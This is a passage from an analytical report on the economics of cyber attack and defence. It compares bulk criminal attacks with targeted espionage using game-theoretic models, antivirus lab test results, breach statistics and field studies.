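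The values of *p*, *d* and *n* in these examples don't come from measurements of a real network. Lohn presents the models as simplifications meant to build intuition and doesn't claim they settle whether AI will favour attack or defence. They are most useful for identifying what a defender would have to measure, above all the share of failed attempts that anyone notices.

### When it is rational to wait for an attack

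Lohn's defender builds all the layers in advance, but many real defenders wait to see which attacks occur and then block those. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) shows that waiting can be a sensible use of money rather than a sign of negligence.

In this model, a defender protects an asset against several possible attacks and can pay to block each one. The defender knows what every defence costs but has only a rough idea of which attacks are easiest. The attacker knows which are easiest and, in each round, uses the cheapest one still open. The defender sees this attack and can block it before the next round. If the defender does, the attacker moves on to the next-cheapest attack, and stops when none is profitable.

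Card fraud in the UK followed this pattern. Banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, and fraud in shops fell as they had expected. Fraudsters quickly turned to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection and to purchases that didn't require the physical card. The banks had underestimated how much fraud on those purchases would rise, and many later introduced PIN readers for online transactions.

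In Böhme and Moore's main example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns 5%, or $50,000. Each attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender expects the easiest of 25 possible attacks to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others to cost $1,000 more than the one before. The table compares a defender who can invest only once with one who can add defences after each round.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences | One chance: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: initial defences | Repeated chances: rounds with an attack |
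|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, the defender who can wait buys fewer defences at first and suffers more attacks, but gets a return of 52.8% on security spending instead of 31.2%, because the defender learns from the attacks where to spend. At high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance buys nothing, since any defence is likely to be in the wrong place. Waiting is less attractive when defences require a large initial outlay, and Böhme and Moore find that at moderate uncertainty the defender then buys more protection at the start.

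This is close to a formal version of the third step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that society can learn from failures as they come. It also shows that this step requires the defender to still have the asset after an attack. In the example, an attack takes only half of what the asset earns. If a single attack destroyed the asset, the loss would equal 20 rounds of earnings, and there would be no later round in which to use the lesson. The best policy would then put much more weight on preventing the first attack.

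The defender also has to notice an attack to learn which link is weakest and block it. A spy who copies files without leaving an obvious trace can use the same link again in the next round. Even if the defender catches the spy, repairing the link may not deter further attacks. Böhme and Moore's attacker stops when the remaining attacks are no longer profitable, but an intelligence service may carry on well past that point.

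Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses. They accept that waiting may be best for a company but bad for the public, for instance when attackers hijack the company's computers and use them to attack others.

### Control that changes hands unseen

In the game FlipIt, a defender can't tell whether an intruder is present but can still act as if one were. Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels and Alina Oprea, of the research laboratory at the login-token maker RSA, and Ronald Rivest, of MIT, described the game in *FlipIt* (2013). They cite the break-in at RSA as an example of the attacks they wanted to model.

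Two players compete for one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either can take control at any time by paying to make a move. The attacker moves by breaking in, and the defender might move by changing the password or reinstalling the server's software. Neither player sees the other's moves, and each learns who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time they were in control minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time.

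Suppose the defender resets a server every month and the attacker breaks in every two months, with neither knowing the other's schedule. The attacker moves in half of the months, on average halfway through, and so controls the server a quarter of the time. If both play the best regular schedule and a reset costs the defender less than a break-in costs the attacker, the attacker's share of the time is

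*k*₀ / (2*k*₁)

where *k*₀ is the cost of a reset and *k*₁ the cost of a break-in. With resets at a tenth of the cost of break-ins, the attacker is in control 5% of the time. Van Dijk and his co-authors therefore recommend making resets cheap, for example by running servers as virtual machines that the defender can quickly restore from a clean copy.

An attacker who learns does much better against a defender who resets on a regular schedule. If the attacker finds out at each break-in when the last reset took place, they can work out the schedule, break in right after every reset and keep control nearly all the time. Passwords make this easy, because a thief can check whether a stolen password still works by trying to log in. The owner who changes it doesn't find out whether anyone had stolen it.

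*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, recommends resetting at random intervals instead of following the widespread practice of changing passwords every 90 days. Against an attacker who learns the time of the last reset, one such strategy gives the defender a score of only 0.13 if break-ins and resets cost the same, but 0.75 if a break-in costs four times as much as a reset. The highest possible score is close to 1.

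Frequent resets can also make an attacker give up. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as ten days of control are worth. An attacker who doesn't know the defender's schedule controls the system for at most half of each interval between resets, on average, so resets less than 20 days apart make the attack unprofitable. An attacker who can time each break-in perfectly has control for almost the whole interval, so resets have to be less than ten days apart to deter the attack.

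FlipIt is more encouraging than the weakest-link model for a defender who misses most intrusions, because a reset removes even an unnoticed intruder. Monitoring still helps, since any information about the opponent's moves improves a player's results, according to van Dijk and colleagues. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, describes a version by Pham and Cid in which players can check who is in control before moving, as a company does when it orders a security assessment.

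But the game assumes that the defender can survive a loss of control. The damage grows with the time the attacker spends inside and stops at the next reset. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) make a similar assumption in *Assessing the risk of advanced persistent threats*, where they add up an organisation's losses over the length of an attack. This assumption suits an intruder who reads a ministry's mail month after month, but not one who needs a single file or wants to wreck a machine once. Van Dijk and his co-authors say the game fits attackers who seek lasting control rather than a one-time mission.

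For resources where even a brief loss of control would be very damaging, Bowers and colleagues advise resetting the resource often enough that the attacker gives up. The required frequency depends on how much the attacker values access. If one hour with a ministry's files would make a break-in worthwhile, the defender would have to reset the system more than once an hour to deter an attacker who can time break-ins perfectly.

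## Tests and field data on automated defence against bulk attacks

Lohn's models include the chance that a layer of defence fails, and his examples use illustrative values for it. Laboratory tests have measured something close to that chance for bulk attacks, and current security products miss roughly one attack in 100. Some of the same products also do well against targeted methods, but there is much less evidence for this.

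### How a filter learns from volume

A mail filter or antivirus program checks whether new messages or files resemble known attacks. The simplest tool is a signature, a short description of a known malicious file, which the vendor writes once and sends to every customer. Machine learning goes further by using many labelled examples to find which features are more common in malicious files than in harmless ones. Hoffman (2021) explains in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* that such systems can group similar samples and, ideally, recognise previously unseen malware.

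In a hypothetical bulk attack, a criminal sends a million copies of a phishing email over ten hours, and one recipient in 1,000 reports it. If the mail provider needs 20 reports to be confident that the email is phishing, it has them after about 20,000 deliveries, or 12 minutes. A filter that updates immediately then blocks the other 98% of copies. If the update takes an hour, another 100,000 copies get through and the filter blocks only 88%. Providers therefore want many customers and fast retraining, because each report helps protect everyone who hasn't yet received the message.

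Criminals respond by making every copy slightly different. Loeven (2012), in *Threat prevalence*, wrote that antivirus vendors typically received 100,000 or more unique malicious files a day, the vast majority of them minor variations on existing malware. Such changes can briefly defeat a signature, but the variants still share many features that a filter can learn. So far, malware that criminals write with the help of AI also seems to resemble existing malware. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study that draws on almost a hundred organisations, the median piece of AI-assisted malware had 55 known predecessors that performed the same function. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one predecessor or none.

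A message written for one official gives the filter almost no data to work with. At the reporting rate above, the official has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it, and any report would come after the message had arrived. The provider would then have no further copies to block unless the attacker reused the message or the tool on someone else.

The vendor also has less reason to work on it, as Gardiner and colleagues pointed out. Loeven, who worked for a security company, argued that even a customer with hundreds of thousands of computers matters little to a vendor with tens of millions of consumers. His 2012 opinion piece is better evidence of the incentive than of how quickly vendors respond today.

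Hoffman describes a more direct conflict between the two kinds of defence. A learning system uses any pattern that improves its predictions, including accidental ones. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Researchers who took apart a commercial antivirus program found a similar shortcut and used it to get malware classified as harmless. Developers can train a system to ignore such shortcuts, but this often makes it less accurate on ordinary malware.

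A vendor whose customers mostly face bulk attacks therefore has reason to prefer accuracy, and a government office that buys the same product gets the same compromise. This supports the case for two separate arms races better than a difference in success rates would, because it means that progress in one can hold back the other. Hoffman says researchers have seen the trade-off in a range of settings, but says only that the two aims "may be" fundamentally in conflict.

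### Results against bulk attacks

A mail provider that publishes its own block rate can count only the attacks it has recognised. A phishing email that got through unreported looks like ordinary mail in the provider's records. Independent laboratories avoid this problem by testing with attacks they supply.

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, ran 16 business security products through two tests for its *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026). In one, it exposed Windows 11 computers running the products to 200 live threats, such as malicious web addresses. The products' protection rates ranged from 95.5% to 100%, and 40 of the 3,200 trials (1.25%) ended with a compromised computer. In the other test, each product stopped between 96% and 100% of 1,000 recent malware samples.

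None of the products raised a false alarm on common business software, but some did on less common programs. Elastic's product was the only one to stop everything in both tests. It was also one of three with a "high" number of false alarms (31 to 65) on non-business software.

The German laboratory AV-TEST reports similar results in *Cyberattacks ransomware and infostealers hijacking a Windows automation tool* (2026). Seven of eight consumer packages stopped every attack in a test with ransomware and data-stealing programs, and nearly all of the nine business products had flawless results. In the August 2026 round of AV-TEST's *Business Windows Client* (2026), products from Acronis and AhnLab each got the maximum six points for protection, for performance and for usability.

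These scores are for well-configured computers. AV-Comparatives invites vendors to choose the settings for its business tests, as a company's administrator would, and notes that some business products come with all their protection features switched off. A small firm that never changes the settings may have much less protection than the computers tested.

### The same products against targeted methods

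AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025 (Enterprise)* (2025) covers methods that targeted attackers use. The testers built 15 attacks by hand and ran each against six business products on fully patched computers. The attacks arrived in five ways, including personalised phishing emails, removable drives and stolen accounts. An attack counted as successful if it opened a stable connection that let the attacker control the computer. Five of the six vendors also took part in the bulk tests of spring 2026.

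| Vendor | Protection rate, 200 live web threats | Protection rate, 1,000 malware samples | Targeted attacks stopped, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avast | 99.5% | 99.8% | 13 |
| Bitdefender | 100% | 99.5% | 15 |
| CrowdStrike | 98.5% | 99.7% | 15 |
| ESET | 99.5% | 99.2% | 15 |
| Kaspersky | 99.5% | 99.6% | 13 |

Together, these five products missed 28 of 6,000 bulk attacks (0.5%) and four of 75 targeted ones (5%). The sixth, from NetSecurity, missed six of the 15 targeted attacks. A higher miss rate for targeted attacks is what one would expect, but the numbers are small. A product that missed 18% of targeted attacks in the long run would still have a 5% chance of stopping all 15, so the three perfect scores don't show that those products are as good against targeted attacks as against bulk malware.

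The vendors also chose whether to take part. Eight products stopped between 12 and 15 of the attacks in the consumer version, AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025), but the other vendors in the laboratory's main consumer series had opted out beforehand. The pass marks suggest that the laboratory expects products in general to do worse against targeted attacks than against bulk ones. A business product has to stop at least 90% of bulk attacks to earn certification, but only eight of the 15 targeted ones. A consumer product earns an award for stopping five, because in the laboratory's experience many consumer products don't protect effectively against targeted attacks.

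A block rate also means less when the attacker can choose the attack. Avast's product stopped 13 of the 15 attacks (87%), which would be a fair estimate of its protection if attackers picked from the list at random. But an attacker with a copy of the product could test all 15 privately and use one of the two that worked. Seven of the 15 attacks got past at least one of the six business products, and one got past three.

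State-made tools are not especially hard to detect once somebody has found them, and in tests by AV-Comparatives (2026), novelty helped attackers more than state sponsorship did. The laboratory tested 14 consumer products on 7,579 malware samples from 126 publicly documented APT groups, and every product detected more than 99% of the original samples when they ran. When the testers altered the files slightly without changing what the malware did, some products detected fewer of them. The laboratory's summary, *APT Detection Coverage Test 2026* (AV-Comparatives, 2026), attributes this to the products' limited ability to generalise beyond known malware.

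MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation, tests security products by imitating the operations of known groups. According to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025), the latest round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal gang, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group. Eleven companies took part, and several announced perfect scores. Sophos, for instance, claims that its product produced useful alerts for every step of both operations.

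MITRE doesn't rank participants, so claims about ranking are the vendors' own interpretations of the results. Sophos's business product stopped 96.6% of the samples in AV-Comparatives' malware test, the second-lowest rate among 16 products, although its settings may have differed from those in MITRE's evaluation. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* lists Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks among the notable vendors that didn't take part. MITRE imitated a criminal gang and a state group but no bulk attack, so its results are relevant to whether state sponsorship matters but can't show whether a product that stops bulk malware also stops a targeted intrusion.

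### What the tests leave out

Laboratories can test products only against attacks they can collect or build. AV-Comparatives built its targeted attacks with widely available toolkits. According to AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), SE Labs, another testing company, also used well-established techniques in its targeted attacks. An intelligence service may exploit a flaw that no tester knows about, and testers can't tell from a product's score against known techniques how it would handle such an attack.

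The simulated attacker in a laboratory test doesn't learn either. When a product blocks one attack, the tester moves on to the next on the list, whereas a real intruder might spend a month finding out why the attack failed. The results therefore help estimate *p*, the chance that a single attempt gets through, but not how *p* changes by the twentieth attempt.

AV-Comparatives' targeted test also ends when the attacker gains control of one computer. The lab's *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) runs 50 targeted scenarios that continue past that point, through the attacker's spread inside the network to the final theft or damage. But a scripted scenario can't measure whether a tired security team would notice an alert on a Friday evening.

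Real attackers can avoid the protected computers. Kutscher reports that some espionage groups target routers and remote-access devices, which typically can't run this kind of security software. A perfect score on Windows 11 computers is irrelevant to such break-ins.

### A few flaws draw most attacks

Records of real attacks avoid some of these problems because the attackers chose their own methods. In *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation*, Allodi analysed 75.7 million attacks that Symantec's security products recorded between July 2009 and December 2012. The attacks were spread very unevenly across the 374 software flaws they exploited.

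| Software | Exploited flaws | Attacks (millions) | Share of attacks on the top 10% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 87 | 47.3 | 96.5% |
| Plug-ins, such as Flash Player | 86 | 24.8 | 31.0% |
| Office and similar programs | 146 | 3.2 | 98.3% |
| Browsers | 55 | 0.6 | 91.3% |

About nine flaws in Windows accounted for some 60% of all the recorded attacks. For three of the four types of software, fewer than 10% of the exploited flaws accounted for more than 90% of the attacks. The exception was plug-ins, which made up a third of the total. Allodi suggests that people seldom updated their plug-ins, so attackers could keep exploiting old flaws. Java plug-in flaws that became public after 2010 followed the general pattern.

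Allodi attributes the pattern to bulk attackers' reluctance to replace a tool that still works, which he calls the "Law of the Work-Averse Attacker". In the two examples he plots, QuickTime and Internet Explorer, attacks on one flaw tended to rise as attacks on another fell. He offers the law as a first, informal attempt at an explanation and leaves a proper test for later.

This concentration helps defenders because a handful of fixes or signatures can stop most attacks, and last month's records show which flaws to fix first. Attackers will switch to other flaws, but switching costs them money, and their new tool soon shows up in the records too.

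None of this protects someone an attacker has singled out, since that attacker may use a flaw nobody else is using. Allodi restricts his conclusions to untargeted attacks, because the data come mostly from consumers' computers and a single targeted attack would be negligible among millions of others. The records also contain only attacks that Symantec's products detected, so a method that evaded them would not appear.

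The data are well over a decade old, and newer figures suggest that many organisations are slow to use the advantage. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 to 43 days. Patching may also come too late, since Kutscher estimates that attackers now begin to exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before its maker issues a fix.

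### Why rare attacks bring mostly false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the base rate, the share of events that are attacks, is low enough. Stefan Axelsson applied this point to intrusion detection in 2000.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 99.9% of attacks and for 0.1% of harmless messages. If *b* is the base rate, the probability that an alarm is right is

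0.999*b* / (0.999*b* + 0.001(1 − *b*))

The table gives the expected number of alarms for a million messages.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 499,500 | 500 | 99.9% |
| One in 1,000 | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| One in a million | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A spam filter works near the top of the table, and a harmless message wrongly sent to the spam folder is usually a small nuisance. Someone looking for a spy in a ministry's network works near the bottom. If the network produces a million events a day and each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 21 people would have to work full-time to find the one real attack. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help them. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

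The same arithmetic applies to Herley's criminals when they look for viable victims. The detector's alarm is 999 times as common among attacks as among harmless messages. That makes it much stronger evidence than a positive mammogram, but still too weak for events this rare. A second detector that was just as good and made independent mistakes would multiply the odds by another 999. If the defender acted only when both detectors raised an alarm, about half of those joint alarms would be right even if only one message in a million were an attack. As with Lohn's layers, this works only if the detectors don't share weaknesses.

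AV-Comparatives warns that false alarms also make people less careful, since users who see many of them will sooner or later ignore a genuine warning. Vendors seem to take false alarms into account too. In the targeted test for businesses, most vendors left out or switched off their tools for endpoint detection and response, which watch a computer for suspicious behaviour. AV-Comparatives suggests they did so because the same settings apply in all its business tests, where some of these functions can slow computers down and raise more false alarms. Features that might help against a rare intruder can therefore lower a vendor's scores in the tests of everyday use.

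The problem is less severe for known malware. A signature that matches one exact file almost never matches a harmless one, so its alarms are reliable even when the file is extremely rare. The problem is most severe for detectors that look for unusual behaviour, which a defender needs against attacks that have no signature.

### Blocked attacks and prevented harm

A filter's block rate doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. If a filter improves from blocking 90% of messages to blocking 99%, a criminal who sends ten times as many will deliver as many as before. Attackers can also switch from email to other methods. Email phishing fell to 6% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, which suggests that filters have made email a worse way in, but voice phishing became the second most common way in, after software flaws (32%). Some groups now phone a company's IT help desk and persuade the staff to let them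 past its login checks, which a mail filter can't prevent.

Phishing accounted for 16% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, the same as the year before, which makes the decline of phishing look less certain. Mandiant's figures cover its own investigations, whereas Verizon's combine more than 22,000 breaches from many contributors and may include phishing by phone or text message. Still, if better filters had greatly reduced phishing everywhere, Verizon's data would probably show some fall too.

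Ransomware, whose operators often choose their victims, rose from 44% to 48% of breaches in the same report. This doesn't prove that filters are getting worse, because the figure is a share of successful breaches and excludes the attacks that filters stopped. Ransomware's share could grow simply because other kinds of breach became rarer. A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean larger payments, since 69% of victims didn't pay and the median ransom fell from $150,000 to $139,875.

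The harm from each missed attack can also grow while the block rate stays the same. Kutscher describes criminals who get into a network by crude means, such as malicious advertisements, and pass the access on to a more dangerous group. The median time before the second group took over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A routine malware alert can therefore be the only warning of a serious attack. Kutscher advises companies to treat it as one, but this is hard for a security team that already gets a thousand false alarms a day.

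Attackers who move to the telephone still lose reach. Someone has to make each call, so voice phishing doesn't scale in Herley's sense. But each attempt is more likely to work. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, the median success rate was 40% higher for voice and text messages than for email, although the figure for voice and text rests on only 35 campaigns. As with Herley's tailored emails, a gain of that size doesn't make up for the smaller reach unless each victim is worth a lot of money or software can hold the conversations for almost nothing.

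## Breach statistics and field studies that compare the two kinds

Laboratory tests measure how well a product stops attacks the tester chose. Companies that investigate real break-ins see the attacks that got past such products. Their figures show that spies stay hidden much longer than other intruders, but aren't enough to tell which kind of attacker succeeds more often, because investigators seldom hear about failed attacks.

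### How long intruders stay

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, still far below the 146 days that Fixed Intel gives for 2015. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers, which had a median of 122 days. Slightly fewer intrusions were discovered within a week, and more lasted between a week and six months.

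The 14-day median covers every kind of case, including espionage, so the median for criminals alone is probably shorter. But dwell time measures different things for criminals and spies, because a ransomware gang ends its own dwell time when it locks the victim's files and asks for money.

| Who first alerted the victim | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 52% | 41% |
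| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

A gang that encrypts a victim's files on its fifth day reveals itself, so its dwell time is at most five days even if the victim had no other way to detect it. A spy has no reason to reveal itself. Part of the difference between dwell times of 14 and 122 days therefore reflects the attackers' goals, and only the rest reflects how hard they were to find.

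North Korean IT workers get in by being hired, so their 122-day dwell time is in effect the time an employer takes to discover whom it has hired. Several experts told Verizon that some of these workers had been among their employers' best new recruits. Because they do productive work through accounts the company gave them, they would be hard to spot for a security team looking for signs of an intrusion.

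Victims found the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. According to longform.social, the median dwell time was nine days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider reported it. Good monitoring would produce that difference, but so would careless intruders. If victims' own tools catch careless intruders quickly, outsiders are left to report the stealthy ones.

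### The intrusions that nobody found

Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that someone has discovered. Suppose 100 organisations suffer an intrusion and 40 never find out. The published median comes from the other 60. If the 40 undiscovered intrusions count as longer than the rest, the median for all 100 is roughly the 50th shortest dwell time, which is near the 83rd percentile of the 60.

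More generally, if a share *u* of intrusions is never found, the true median lies at this percentile of the discovered cases:

50 / (1 − *u*)

Converting the percentile into days requires an assumption about how dwell times are distributed. The table is based on the median of 122 days for espionage and on the assumption that each intrusion eventually discovered had the same chance of discovery every day.

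| Share of intrusions never found | Percentile of the discovered cases | True median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50th | 122 days |
| 20% | 63rd | 173 days |
| 40% | 83rd | 315 days |
| 50% or more | None | No finite value |

Nobody knows the real share, so the table shows only how sensitive the median is to it. The error is probably much larger for spies than for ransomware gangs, since a gang has to contact its victim to demand a ransom. Criminals who quietly collect passwords could also go unnoticed for a long time.

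The same problem makes trends hard to interpret. If defenders start searching a part of their networks they used to ignore and find ten three-year-old intrusions, the median dwell time rises even though the defence has improved. Some of the increase from 11 to 14 days could have come from better searching rather than quieter attackers, but Mandiant's figures don't distinguish the two.

### Devices without monitoring software

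The longest dwell times in the 2025 investigations averaged 393 days and involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder return at will). The attackers installed it on network appliances, such as the routers and remote-access gateways that connect an organisation to the internet.

Endpoint detection and response tools typically can't run on these devices. According to Kutscher, attackers can use a device's own functions to copy passwords and other sensitive data from the traffic passing through it. They may then have what they need without accessing an employee's computer, where the security software runs.

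These devices are also hard to investigate because they have little storage and keep few traces. BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and the usual clean-up. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so if they discover an intrusion after 393 days, they have lost the records of its first 303, including those that would show how the attacker got in. Without those records, the defender can't be sure that the clean-up is complete, as Lohn's more hopeful results require.

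Ransomware gangs also use such blind spots. They attack hypervisors, the programs that run many virtual computers on one physical machine and that often can't run standard monitoring tools. A gang can disable all the virtual computers at once by encrypting the underlying storage. In Verizon's data, which consist mostly of financially motivated breaches, network devices were involved in 5% of cases, up from 1.5% a year earlier. The lack of monitoring helps any intruder who knows about it, but it's more useful to one who wants to stay for a year.

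Kutscher's finding that exploitation begins on average seven days before a fix also concerns these devices. That figure is a mean, which a few extreme cases can dominate. If attackers began to exploit nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean would also be minus seven days, yet prompt patching would stop nine of the ten. The mean shows that attackers exploit some flaws well before a fix, but not how many flaws a fast-patching organisation could still close in time.

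### Who the attackers are

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report covers the year to 31 October 2025 and draws on contributions from police forces, insurers, law firms and forensic companies. Outsiders were responsible for 88% of the breaches and insiders for 12%, and many of those insiders had made honest mistakes.

Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* lists organised crime at 87% of external actors and state-affiliated groups at 15%. Money was a motive in 88% of breaches and espionage in 13%. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because a breach may have several attackers or motives. The type of external actor was known for 16,491 breaches, so state-affiliated groups were involved in about 2,500 recorded breaches in one year.

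The shares vary widely from one group of victims to another.

| Victims | Breaches | Financial motive | Espionage motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized businesses | 7,152 | 100% | None listed |
| Finance and insurance | 1,300 | 98% | 3% |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 87% | 15% |
| Education | 1,252 | 78% | 21% |
| Public administration | 2,410 | 69% | 33% |
| Utilities | 597 | 36% | 71% |

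The economics of the two attackers would predict roughly this pattern. Criminals attack wherever they can get paid, and small firms pay ransoms too. Spies choose targets that hold information they want, or where access might be useful in a conflict. A regional bank and a power company therefore face different attackers, even if both have weak defences.

Differences in the data could produce some of the same pattern. Verizon finds an espionage motive in only 3% of breaches in North America, compared with 27% and 36% in the regions that cover Europe, the Middle East, Africa, Asia and the Pacific. The low North American share more likely reflects the large number of ransomware cases in the data than a lack of interest in the United States among foreign intelligence services. Verizon says its view of each region depends on disclosure laws and on where its contributors do business.

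The shares also jump from year to year. According to ASIS International, espionage was the motive in 3% of manufacturing breaches in Verizon's 2024 edition and 20% in the 2025 edition. A year later it was 15%. Spies may have targeted manufacturers more, but such a large change in one year could also mean that a new contributor supplied a different sort of case.

Verizon and Mandiant report opposite trends in espionage. In Verizon's data, espionage fell from 17% of breaches in the 2025 edition (reported in DomainTools, 2025) to 13% in the 2026 edition. In Mandiant's data, espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups it observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Both can be right because Verizon counts breaches and Mandiant counts groups, and one criminal group may be behind hundreds of breaches. Neither series alone can show whether state-sponsored intrusion is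 growing.

Verizon puts the statistical uncertainty of its breach figures at no more than 0.9 percentage points. That covers only random sampling error, and the larger errors come from which breaches reach the sample. Verizon warns that classified breaches are less likely to be included and that ransomware may be overrepresented because examples are so plentiful.

Ransomware gangs also exaggerate the lists of victims they publish. When Verizon compared these lists with payments to the gangs' known cryptocurrency wallets, the median gang had received money from only about 9% of the victims it named, whereas 31% of victims paid in Verizon's separate data on ransom cases. The gap suggests that gangs invent or recycle some victims, although victims who pay quickly may never be listed, which would also lower the figure. Spies have an incentive to hide their intrusions, so the public record probably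 overstates crime and understates espionage, by amounts that nobody has measured.

The two kinds of attacker seem to be converging in how they get in. DomainTools notes that in the 2025 edition, about 70% of breaches with an espionage motive began with a software flaw, compared with 20% of all breaches. By the 2026 edition, the figure for all breaches had risen to 31%, making flaws the most common way in. If criminals now depend more on flaws in internet-facing devices, defences against one group should increasingly help against the other. That would weaken the case for two wholly separate races, at least at the point of entry.

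### Zero-days found in hindsight

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at Symantec's research laboratory, looked for past attacks that everyone had missed. They had records of when files, both harmless and malicious, had appeared on 11 million computers around the world. They took malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws and checked whether any had circulated before the flaw became public. If so, someone had been using the flaw as a zero-day.

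"Before We Knew It" (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to a zero-day attack. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks on the same flaws grew up to 100,000-fold.

The last result shows one flaw passing from one kind of attacker to the other. An attacker who knows of a secret flaw has reason to use it sparingly, because each extra victim increases the chance of discovery. Disclosure removes that reason, and bulk attackers then copy the method. Defenders get plenty of samples only after this, by which time the original attacker may already have what they wanted.

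The study is too old to be a guide to current durations, and its sample is small, with 18 flaws and data from ordinary Windows computers. Its method can detect an attack only if the flaw eventually became public and Symantec had identified the malicious file, so it would miss the best-hidden attacks. Still, 11 out of 18 is a rare direct indication of how many attacks records made at the time can leave out.

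Both governments and criminals use zero-days today. In *Hello 0-Days, My Old Friend* (2025), Google counted 75 that attackers had exploited in 2024. Just over half of those it could attribute were used for espionage, a category that included government-backed groups and customers of spyware companies. Criminals used some of the others. Attribution is the weak part of this count because Google could not identify many of the attackers, and the most careful ones are presumably the hardest to identify.

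### Targeted but not advanced

The term "advanced persistent threat" implies that persistent attackers also have advanced tools. Two field studies from 2014 tested this idea against attacks on civil-society groups, which interest governments but can't afford much security.

In *A Look at Targeted Attacks Through the Lense of an NGO*, Stevens Le Blond and colleagues analysed malicious emails received over four years by two members of a human-rights organisation representing a minority living in China. The attackers tailored the language and subject of the emails to the recipients and often posed as someone the recipient knew. Most of the attachments exploited recent but already public flaws. Over a quarter of the malware could be linked to groups that had reportedly also attacked political and industrial organisations.

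Seth Hardy and colleagues found much the same in *Targeted Threat Index*, a study of ten civil-society organisations over four years. The malware was technically fairly simple, and the attackers put more work into making the emails convincing. The researchers therefore proposed an index that multiplies a 0-to-5 score for the quality of the deception by a 1-to-2 score for technical sophistication. A perfectly tailored email with crude malware scores 5, while a poorly tailored one with a deception score of 1 can't score more than 2, however sophisticated the malware is.

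This ranking is a judgement about what makes an attack dangerous, but it is consistent with attackers' incentives. An intelligence service that can get into an organisation with an old flaw and a convincing phishing message has no reason to risk exposing a zero-day. Simple tools are therefore weak evidence of a weak attacker. RAND's experts reached the same conclusion about exposed passwords.

Hardy and colleagues estimated that a simple change, giving up email attachments, could eliminate up to 95% of the malicious documents emailed to two of the three Tibetan groups in the study. But *Shifting Tactics* (2016), from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a long-running campaign against Tibetans that had moved from malicious documents towards stealing account passwords. The researchers thought this might be a response to the community's efforts to avoid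 attachments. A spammer would have had little reason to adapt to the habits of such a small group.

Civil-society groups sometimes face much better tools. In 2023, the Citizen Lab reported in *BLASTPASS* that an attacker had used Pegasus, a commercial spyware program, against the iPhone of an employee at a civil-society organisation in Washington. The attack exploited previously unknown flaws and didn't require the victim to click on anything, so being careful with attachments wouldn't have prevented it.

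### Whether targeted campaigns routinely succeed

The long dwell times and the 2,500 recorded breaches show that successful targeted campaigns are common in absolute terms. Establishing that such campaigns routinely succeed would also require the number of attempts, because that is a claim about their success rate.

Breach statistics leave that number out by design. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue writes that an attack appears in the data only if it succeeds, someone notices it, a contributor has a record of it, and that record meets Verizon's quality standards.

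State-affiliated groups and organised criminals appear in recorded breaches in a ratio of 15 to 87, which is consistent with a wide range of relative success rates. If states make one attempt for every thousand that criminals make, a state's attempt succeeds about 170 times as often. If states make one for every six, the two succeed about equally often. The first assumption is surely closer to the truth, given how many messages bulk attackers send, but the breach data can't be used to determine how close.

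The measured success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose that each of a spy's emails has a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others. Sending ten emails to a target gives the spy about a 5% chance of getting in, while sending a thousand gives about a 99% chance. A spy who sends every target a thousand emails would therefore have a success rate of 0.5% per email but about 99% per target.

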